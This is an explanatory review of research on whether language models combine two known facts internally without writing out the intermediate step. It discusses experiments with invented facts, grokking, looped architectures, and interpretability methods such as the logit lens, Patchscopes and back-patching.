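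In their account, fine-tuning stores the new fact as a change to some of the model's parameters. Other parts of the model, which they call extractive structures, use the stored information to produce the answer to a related question. They propose that a model learns these structures during its original training, when the training text includes an implication of a fact the model has already learned.

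The order of the training text should therefore matter. If a model has already learned that someone lives in Tokyo, training it on a sentence saying that people in that person's city speak Japanese can strengthen a route that goes through Tokyo. A model trained on that sentence first has no such route to strengthen and can only memorise the sentence. Feng and colleagues found this effect in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. As the theory also predicts, they could transfer the structures by grafting weights, and the transferred structures then produced the implications of counterfactual facts.

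This could help explain why models could use Nadia's favourite language, since they would already have learned how to get from a language to its creator. But the order of training does not seem to explain the failure with Russ and Hay. In the staged experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught both kinds of single fact before the two-hop questions, then repeated the cycle, and Llama still failed. Balesni and colleagues also point out that Feng and colleagues' results cover a single type of link, such as the one between a person and a city, so the results may not hold for other kinds of fact.

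### Models that start with no knowledge

Researchers have even more control if they train a model from scratch, because then everything it knows comes from their data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) introduced a design that later studies have reused. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 random facts. The entities are symbols, so a fact might link entity 12 to entity 950 through relation 7.

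One group contained 95% of the facts and the other contained 5%. The model trained on every single-hop fact, but its two-hop training questions came only from the larger group. It was then tested on new two-hop questions from each group.

An eight-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it answered at most 9.2% of the new questions from the larger group correctly. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of them correctly. Improvement that comes long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking.

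Their explanation is that combining facts eventually takes less storage than memorising every answer. In one setting, the training data had 40,000 single-hop facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, or 7.2 questions for every single-hop fact in the larger group. A model that memorised everything would have to store 313,600 items. A model that combined facts would need at most two copies of each single-hop fact, or 80,000 items. It needs the extra copy because it looks up the second fact in later layers than the first.

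Training methods tend to favour the more efficient solution in the long run, partly through weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero. The model should therefore switch sooner if there are more two-hop questions per fact, and it did. With 18 questions per fact, it reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at the same ratio made no real difference, and neither did using a larger model, except that it needed fewer training steps.

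The model never succeeded on questions built from the smaller group of facts, even after 2 million training steps. It had learned these facts, but nothing in training had pushed it to store a second copy of them in the later layers.

The same researchers found no such failure when the model had to identify which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute such as age. The model can look up both ages at the same time and in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After long training, it could compare even entities that had never appeared in a comparison. The obstacle is therefore having to find one fact before the other, rather than needing two facts.

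*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a model can follow the same internal path on familiar facts before and after grokking, and that long training mostly fits memorised facts into a structure that already exists. It also finds that a model that has grokked may not transfer its ability to new facts as expected. High accuracy after long training therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a general way of combining facts.

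### Which of the two facts needs practice?

Wang and colleagues tested questions in which both facts came from the same group. Zhang and colleagues used the same design but tested all four combinations of groups. Their small model could combine two facts only if the second had already appeared in other two-hop questions. Each of their test sets has a two-letter label, with one letter for each fact, in order. "I" means the fact came from the larger group, which supplied the two-hop training questions, and "O" means the model had seen the fact only by itself.

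For example, suppose the training data includes a question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, who is Hay. Answering it trains the model to use Hay's birthplace as the second step.

- **II:** Hay also has a sister, who appears in other two-hop training questions. The model has to name the birthplace of the sister's sibling. Both facts are practised, but this combination is new.
- **OI:** A man called Kim has a friend, Hay, and the model has seen this only as a single fact. It has to name the birthplace of Kim's friend.
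- **IO:** The model knows where Hay works, but has seen this only as a single fact. It has to name the employer of Russ's spouse.
- **OO:** The model has to name the employer of Kim's friend.

An ordinary model learned to answer II first and OI much later. It stayed near chance on IO and OO through 3.5 million training steps.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the model so that its last four layers shared their parameters with its first four. This is called a looped architecture, because the model in effect runs the same four layers twice. It finds Hay on the first pass and feeds the result back into the layers that already store her birthplace and employer, so it doesn't need a second copy of those facts. Wang and colleagues had found earlier that sharing parameters let a model answer questions built from the smaller group of facts, though it learned to answer them much more slowly than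 questions built from the larger group.

| Test set | First fact practised in two-hop questions? | Second fact practised? | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Yes | Yes | Near 100% | 100% |
| OI | No | Yes | Over 80% | 97% |
| IO | Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| OO | No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The looped models' scores depend on the details of the model. In an appendix to the paper, a model with shared parameters scored about 80% on OI and 60% on OO, and deeper looped models did better. A version based on Llama's design scored 83% on IO and 54% on OO.

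The researchers also tested their explanation by giving the ordinary model's upper layers extra training on the smaller group of facts. They presented these facts in the internal form that the upper layers would receive during a two-hop question. This substantially improved accuracy on IO and OO without any new two-hop examples, which is good evidence that the upper layers had been the problem.

These results suggest why Balesni and colleagues saw different outcomes. The test questions about Russ and Hay are OO, since neither fact had appeared in a two-hop question. The question about Nadia's favourite language is closer to OI. Her preference for Scala was new, but ordinary text may well have used the creator of a programming language as the second step of some other combination. Zhang and colleagues also link success on OI to other training facts that lead to the same bridge, and many facts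 lead to Scala while only one leads to Hay.

This explanation goes beyond what either study tested, and an eight-layer model trained on symbols may not behave like Llama 3 8B. Researchers could test the explanation by inventing several people connected to Hay and fine-tuning the model on questions that link all but one of them to her birthplace. If the explanation is right, the model should also be able to answer the question for the person left out.

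### How much data does composition need?

Ordinary text may contain far fewer two-hop statements than these small models needed. Zhang and colleagues cite a threshold of about 5.4 two-hop examples per fact for learning to answer II questions, and an estimate of only about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset built from real facts. The data about Russ and Hay has the same ratio, with 450 two-hop facts for the 900 single-hop facts in the practice chains. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given their models too little reason to combine facts, but add that nobody knows whether ordinary training text gives models more reason to do so.

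When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with real facts written in natural language, they had to choose an unusually dense part of the Wikidata5M database. They ranked people by how many facts led to and from them, took the top 100, and added everything directly connected to them. Looped models trained from scratch on this data scored 74% to 79% on IO and 62% to 66% on OO. The method can therefore work with real relations and sentences, but this test did not cover the sparser facts of ordinary text.

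Longer chains also require much more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The models could learn all three, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers they needed grew linearly. For example, if each extra hop required ten times as much data, four hops would require 100 times as much as two.

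Curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easier examples before harder ones, reduced the amount of data needed but did not remove the problem. The steep growth might partly explain why real models do so badly at four hops, although their training text is too different from these datasets for a direct comparison. A small model that fails at four hops may have had too little data, so researchers should try more data before concluding that it can't learn the task.

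### When the training causes the failure

Training a model on invented facts can make it fail even on single-hop questions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorised invented biographies of 100,000 people with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and asked similar questions about the other half. It got none right, even when each biography had appeared 1,350 times in the original training.

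The model had learned the facts but could use them only to continue a biography. Adding more varied versions of the biographies to the original training made it better at answering questions about people it had not practised on. Someone who had tested only the model trained without these versions might have wrongly concluded that language models can't answer questions about what they read.

Balesni and colleagues guarded against this problem with their 30 wordings. They checked the single facts with questions the models had seen in training, so those results alone are weak evidence that the models could use the facts elsewhere. The high scores with written steps are much stronger evidence, because the models had to use both facts to answer new questions. But success with written steps doesn't guarantee that a fact is available for every kind of reasoning.

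*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) draws a similar distinction for facts that a model already knows. It calls a fact active if it supports further generalisation in a given task, and inert if the model can only recall it. One test teaches a model an arbitrary link between Paris and "crab", then checks whether it gives the same answer for Munich. How easily a simple linear method could read a fact from the model's internal states before it learned the link predicted this better than whether the model could recall the fact. The test involves a looser kind of inference than a two-hop question, but it suggests that two models could pass the same knowledge filter even if the facts are more useful to one than to the other.

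The errors therefore mostly run in opposite directions. Associations that filtering misses raise scores on real facts, and poor training lowers scores on invented ones. A score above chance on well-designed invented facts is strong evidence that a model can combine facts, even if the score is only 20%. A score at chance is much weaker evidence that it cannot, unless the researchers can show that the same training works in an easier case. Zhang and colleagues could show this because their ordinary model succeeded on II and OI, though it failed on IO and OO. Balesni and colleagues had no comparable success with two invented facts in separate documents.

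### Which filters are still needed?

Inventing the facts removes the need to search billions of documents, but not the need for other checks.

| Check used with real facts | Is it needed with invented facts? |
|---|---|
| Co-occurrence filter | No, if the researchers keep the head and answer entities in separate documents |
| Filter for clues in names | No, if they assign names at random |
| Knowledge filter | Yes. In the mixed design, the models knew only about 65% of the real second facts |
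| Ablated prompts or a guessing baseline | Yes, if some answers are more common than others |
| Check for written steps | Yes. Balesni and colleagues checked correct answers for the name of the bridge |

Researchers who invent the facts may overlook guessing because they assume all answers are equally likely. When Zhang and colleagues used real relations, they limited each answer to 20% of the questions with the same pair of relations and dropped pairs with fewer than ten different answers. Without such limits, a model could still use a relation-object shortcut, even though it had never seen the head and the answer together.

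The mixed design keeps much of the realism that fully invented facts lack, and researchers could apply it to the cases that proved hardest in SOCRATES. They could teach a model that an invented actress was born in 1921, then ask who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year she was born. No existing text could connect her with Einstein, so a co-occurrence filter would be unnecessary. They would still have to check that the model doesn't answer "Einstein" for every year, for example by inventing actresses born in many different years. If the model succeeded with countries but failed with years, despite learning both kinds of invented fact equally well, the difference could not be due to associations between the head and the answer that a filter had missed.

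## Can the intermediate fact be found inside the model?

Suppose a model is asked for the anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based. It answers "Nokor Reach", and the question has passed every filter. The filters make the known shortcuts unlikely, but they don't show how the model reached the answer. It might have gone from the university to Cambodia to the anthem, or through something else the university's name suggests, such as the Khmer language. Testing with invented facts rules out more of these alternatives, but it doesn't show the computation either.

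If a model's parameters are public, researchers can look for the bridge entity in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A model might represent an intermediate fact without using it to reach the answer. For example, researchers could find "John Lennon" in a hidden state while a model processes "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", even if the model didn't use Lennon to reach Yoko Ono. The song's title might activate his name in any sentence, while the answer comes from a separate association between the song and Ono.

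To find out whether the state affects the answer, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the state while the model is running and see how the answer changes. A convincing test would replace the state with one recorded while the model processed the same question about "Rocket Man", which Elton John performed. If the model then named his husband, David Furnish, the state must have carried information about the performer that the model used.

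Negative results are harder to interpret. If researchers can't decode Lennon, the model may still represent him in a form that their method can't read. And if an intervention makes the answer wrong, that may be only because the altered state is unlike anything the model normally processes.

### Separate evidence for each hop

Before building SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues looked for the two hops separately in LLaMA 2, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. In one prompt, the model must name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The bridge is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is Lula.

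To test the first hop, the researchers took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The entity recall score is the logarithm of the probability for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", and checked whether the original prompt scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

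Changing the song is the weaker test, because "Superstition" alone could make Wonder's name more likely, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Changing the relation keeps the song in the prompt, so a higher score with "singer" suggests that the model used the relation too.

For the second hop, they compared what the model predicts after the two-hop prompt with what it predicts after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the probabilities that the two prompts give to a token, then

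consistency = ½ × the sum over all tokens of (p₁ log p₂ + p₂ log p₁).

A higher consistency score means the predictions are more alike. The researchers calculated whether a tiny change to the hidden state, in the direction that raises the recall of Wonder fastest, would also raise consistency. This is a causal intervention, but it gives only the direction of the effect, so a change that moved the prediction slightly towards Lula would count even if it was far too weak to alter the answer.

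The table shows how often each test succeeded at the best layer.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

The evidence is stronger for the first hop than for the second, and only the first-hop evidence grows with model size. This could help explain why larger models still often fail to combine facts they know.

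Both tests succeeded together in up to 46% of prompts for the 7B model when the song changed, and 38% when the relation changed. Yang and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 25%, which is a low baseline. If the first test succeeds 71% of the time and the second 64%, both would succeed in about 45% of prompts even if their results were independent (0.71 × 0.64). The same calculation for the changed relation gives 40%. The best layers differ between tests, so the comparison is rough, but the averages provide little evidence that the two hops work together.

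The 70B model did much better on some types of prompt. For 12 of the 52 types, it passed both tests in more than 64% of prompts when the song (or other head entity) changed. According to the abstract, the pathway is used in more than 80% of prompts of certain types, but the threshold for counting a type was 64% (0.8 × 0.8). One of the strongest types asks for the anthem of the country that a named president leads, so its bridge is a country, as in the easy questions in SOCRATES.

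These tests included prompts that the models answered wrongly, and the researchers did not filter out prompts that models could answer through shortcuts. The tests therefore measure whether signs of each hop are present, but not how often a model gets the answer by combining facts.

### How Patchscopes works

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, and Yang and colleagues used it to look only for the first token of a name. Biran and colleagues instead used a method called Patchscopes, in which the model itself puts a hidden state into words:

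1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state for the last token of "Imagine" at one layer.
2. Give the same model a second prompt, which pairs Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung with short descriptions and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. While the model processes "x", replace its hidden state at some layer with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue writing. If it names John Lennon, count the saved state as containing him.

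The researchers repeated this for every pair of layers, one from the first prompt and one from the second, and sampled three continuations each time. For a model with 32 layers, that is 3,072 attempts per question (32 × 32 × 3). They report no baseline for how often that many attempts would produce the name of an unrelated musician.

The researchers looked for the bridge entity at the end of the head entity's name and for the answer at the end of the question. In the table, "right" and "wrong" refer to the model's answer to the two-hop question. The last column gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared when the model was right.

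| Model | Bridge decoded, right / wrong | Answer decoded, right / wrong | Layer, bridge → answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% / 41% | 73% / 47% | 8.9 → 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% / 48% | 71% / 33% | 7.7 → 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% / 46% | 74% / 40% | 8.9 → 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% / 57% | 86% / 50% | 27.1 → 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% / 78% | 80% / 65% | 5.4 → 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% / 61% | 77% / 52% | 5.0 → 13.5 |

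Across the models and both groups, Patchscopes detected the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, on average in earlier layers than the answer. This order is expected if the model finds Lennon first and then looks up his spouse, but a shortcut would also delay the answer somewhat. The last token of the question starts with no information about the song, so attention has to bring that information there before even a direct association could produce "Yoko Ono".

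Finding the bridge also does little to predict whether the model will answer correctly. For LLaMA 3 8B, Patchscopes found it equally often in successes and failures, and for Pythia 6.9B slightly more often in failures. Biran and colleagues note that the bridge generally appeared later in failures. In LLaMA 3 8B it appeared three layers later, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier.

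To test whether information about the song reaches the end of the question, the researchers also blocked the last token from attending to the song's title in seven neighbouring layers at a time. If the answer changed, those layers had carried information that affected it. The researchers report that critical information passed between the two positions in 71% to 97% of cases. But these figures include cases where they only decoded the bridge from the last token or from an update to its state, so they don't show what share of cases had causal evidence.

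### Back-patching

If the model finds Lennon in a late layer, the remaining layers may not store the fact about his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with a method called back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same question again, and put the state into an earlier layer at the same token. The model could then process its partial result with layers it had already used.

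Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that the models had answered incorrectly, depending on the model and the token patched, with the highest figure from Pythia 6.9B. For LLaMA 3 8B, patching at the last token of the head entity corrected 39% of failures, and patching at the last token of the question corrected 47%.

A failure counts as corrected if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, and the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B has 3,160. The researchers already know the right answer when they pick the successful pair, but someone using the method would have to choose a pair in advance. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions.

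With so many attempts, some corrections could result from almost any disturbance to the model. If "Yoko Ono" was already the model's second most likely answer, a small change might be enough to make it the first. At least one of the 496 changes would succeed in 39% of questions if each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer.

The only comparison the paper reports is with questions the models had already answered correctly, where back-patching scored 100%. This is a weak control because a question counts as correct if patching between any one pair of layers leaves the answer right, so the score doesn't show how many right answers a particular pair would make wrong. The researchers did not test random states or states from unrelated questions.

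The pattern of successes does offer some support for their explanation. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the end of the question worked best when it moved a state from an upper layer to a low one, which leaves the most layers for repeating the second lookup. Small models trained on symbolic facts also improved when they could run the same layers twice. A stronger test would choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and apply it to the other half, with random states of similar size as a control.

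### Countries and years inside Mistral 7B

For SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes to see whether the gap between country and year questions also appears inside a model. They tested Mistral 7B v0.3 on questions where it could recall both facts. In the Patchscopes prompt, they replaced the example about Syria with one about the video game StarCraft to avoid suggesting a country. Patchscopes produced the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

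This fits the idea that models fail on years because they often don't form a clear representation of the year. But the method may also favour countries, because it counts a success if the bridge appears anywhere in the continuation. If the saved state represented only the university, the model might describe it as "a university in Cambodia", which would count as finding Cambodia. A short description of an actress is more likely to give her nationality than her birth year. The examples in the prompt are also all named things with descriptions, and "1921" fits that pattern less well.

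Yang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning works so much better because writing the bridge ensures that the model represents it clearly from the earliest layers. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work out the bridge internally without writing it, its latent composability was only 6.1%, no better than with the ordinary instruction.

### When the bridge displaces the answer

A model can also represent the bridge clearly and still give the wrong answer. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou's *Back Attention* (2025) tested LLaMA 2 7B on prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. In 568 cases where all three entities were people, the model named the right person 52.3% of the time. In 42.4% of cases it named the bridge, which in this example is Mozart's mother, Maria. In the other 5.3% it skipped the first relation, which in this example would mean naming Mozart's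 own wife, Constanze.

Word order helps explain these errors. When the model processes "mother", it has not yet read "spouse", so its hidden state is the same as if the prompt were "Mozart's mother is". The upper layers are already turning that state into a prediction of "Maria".

To trace what happens next, Yu and colleagues estimated how much each neuron raises the probability of the final prediction, and which earlier neurons activate it. The word "mother" had more influence when the model wrongly answered with the bridge than when it answered correctly. Their explanation is that the last token picks up information about Maria at around layer 28, and the model's last layer is 31. In the few remaining layers, that information makes "Leopold" more likely, but it makes "Maria" even more likely.

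This only partly supports the explanation from Biran and colleagues. In both accounts the bridge appears late, but here the upper layers do store the knowledge needed for the second hop, and the model fails because the bridge competes with the answer.

Yu and colleagues then added a component, back attention, that lets a lower layer use hidden states from higher layers in a second pass. After they trained it, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% for Llama 3 8B and by more than 30 percentage points for three other models. They compared these results with the original models, which had no extra training on the task, so the training itself could explain some of the improvement.

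A cleaner comparison used small models trained from scratch to add two or three numbers. A one-layer model with back attention scored 93.8%, compared with 83.8% for an ordinary one-layer model and 92.5% for a two-layer one. This suggests that reusing a late result can partly make up for having fewer layers, although the task was arithmetic rather than recall.

### Two routes in one model

Khandelwal and Pavlick found evidence that the same model sometimes computes the intermediate result on the way to its answer and sometimes doesn't. For each question where Llama 3 (3B) got every hop and the combined answer right, they recorded the highest reciprocal rank that the intermediate result reached in any layer. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the result is the logit lens's top candidate, 0.5 if it is second and 0.1 if it is tenth.

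In 82% of cases, the value was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate result was usually either almost absent or prominent. It was prominent in nearly all the Spanish antonym cases and almost absent in nearly all the cases about directors' birth years. The values were spread more evenly for one arithmetic task, adding 100 and then doubling.

The researchers then looked for what predicts which route the model takes. For each task, they used 100 examples to fit a single shift from the representation of the input to that of the answer, and tested it on the rest. The better this shift worked, the weaker the signs of the intermediate result (r² = 0.65 across tasks). They suggest that the model can learn some combinations as direct relations during training, and that it works through the hops only for the others.

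The correlation is fairly strong, but the shift may be easy to fit for a different reason. The researchers fitted it to the answer's first token, which for a year may be only its opening digits. Directors' birth years all fall within a limited period, so one shift could come close to most of them regardless of the film.

Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts may also have encouraged the direct route. Each prompt gave ten input-output pairs without naming the relations, to avoid biasing the model towards composing. The prompts from Biran and colleagues describe the bridge directly, with phrases such as "the performer of Imagine", which may make the model more likely to represent it.

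A model that takes a direct route may be using a shortcut learned from its training text, since articles about films often mention the director and sometimes when the director was born. A co-occurrence filter would remove questions that allow this shortcut. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not apply one, so their results don't show how often models take a direct route on questions like those in SOCRATES.

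### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model resolved the hops strictly in order, every bridge should become readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Patchscopes on questions of up to four hops from MQuAKE, a model-editing dataset. It used questions where the model got each individual fact and the combined answer right. The table compares the average layer at which the answer first appeared, read at the end of the question, with the average layer at which the last bridge to appear became readable at the end of the head entity.

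| Model | Hops | Slowest bridge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 8.18 | 9.47 |

With two hops, the bridge appeared before the answer in both models, as expected. With three and four, the answer appeared before at least one of the bridges in Llama 3 8B. The four-hop result held when the researchers filtered out noisy continuations. GPT-J's results are less clear. These averages show a very small reversal at three hops and none at four, but GPT-J answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly.

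Liu and colleagues conclude that models answer longer questions by recalling many related facts at once, rather than resolving one hop per stage. In their account, early layers recall these facts at several positions in the text, and later attention layers select the ones needed for the answer. An early trace of the answer makes the model favour that answer before it has resolved all the steps.

They also tested whether such early traces affect the answer. They ran the question with random noise added to the head entity, then copied one internal value from that run into a normal run and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They report that early recall of facts from later hops influences the choice of answer, especially in the weaker model and on longer questions. This is better evidence than decoding alone because it shows that the model uses something from the early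 layers.

The model may still be using a shortcut. Ju and colleagues found that the head and answer entities of MQuAKE questions often appear together in Wikipedia, so a model could represent the answer early by association, without identifying a bridge entity. Liu and colleagues did not remove such questions, and they discuss shortcuts as one form of early recall.

Repeating the analysis on filtered questions would help distinguish these possibilities. If the answer still appeared before the bridges, the strict order would be wrong even for questions without known shortcuts. If the reversal disappeared, it would mainly be a sign of shortcuts. For two-hop questions, the bridge still usually seems to appear before the answer, at least when the bridge is readable.

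### Could decoding serve as a filter?

Keeping only the questions where researchers can decode the intermediate fact inside the model could raise or lower the score a great deal. Researchers might filter this way because a correct answer looks suspicious when they find no trace of that fact.

Suppose a model can recall both facts in each of 1,000 questions that have passed the other filters. It represents the bridge in 500 of them and uses it to answer 300 correctly. It doesn't represent the bridge in the other 500 and answers them wrongly, so the true success rate is 30%. Suppose also that decoding misses a quarter of the bridges the model represents, at the same rate for right and wrong answers.

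| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every question | 300 ÷ 1,000 | 30% |
| Keep only questions where the bridge is decoded | 225 ÷ 375 | 60% |
| Drop right answers without a decoded bridge, keep all wrong ones | 225 ÷ 925 | 24% |

The second treatment doubles the score because it removes every case where the model failed at the first hop. It measures how often the model completes the second hop after finding the bridge, which is useful to know but doesn't test the same ability. The third treatment lowers the score because it removes 75 genuine successes and no failures.

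A miss rate of a quarter is realistic. In experiments by Biran and colleagues, Patchscopes failed to find the answer in 14% to 29% of cases where the model went on to produce it. The information must have been there in those cases, so the method missed it. Bridges could be harder to find, since the model never has to state them.

Decoding would probably miss some kinds of intermediate fact more often than others. Suppose a model combined the facts in 100 questions, where the intermediate fact was a country in 50 and a year in the other 50, and decoding found 80% of the countries but only 20% of the years. The filter would keep 40 successes involving countries and 10 involving years, so four fifths of the confirmed successes would involve countries. The filter would probably also favour famous people with distinctive names, and models that store facts in a form the decoding method reads well.

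The filter would also let some shortcuts through. A model might represent 1984 when it reads about Scarlett Johansson's birth year but still name the United States because she is American, in which case the bridge would be readable even though the answer didn't depend on it.

Decoding therefore seems unsuitable as a condition for including a question. It is more useful as a follow-up check on the right answers that remain after the ordinary filters. Researchers could report the share of those answers for which the intermediate fact was decoded, and leave the main score unchanged. Outside researchers could do this only for models whose parameters are available, which excludes GPT-4o and Claude.

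For that follow-up, swapping states between questions would be more informative than reading them. Replacing the state for "Imagine" with the one for "Rocket Man" should change the answer to David Furnish. Replacing it with the state for "Jealous Guy", another Lennon song, should leave the answer as Yoko Ono. Passing both tests would be strong evidence that the model used the performer, but many questions where the model did combine the facts might still fail them. Similarly, when Brauer and colleagues swapped states at filler dots, the model usually didn't produce the other question's answer.
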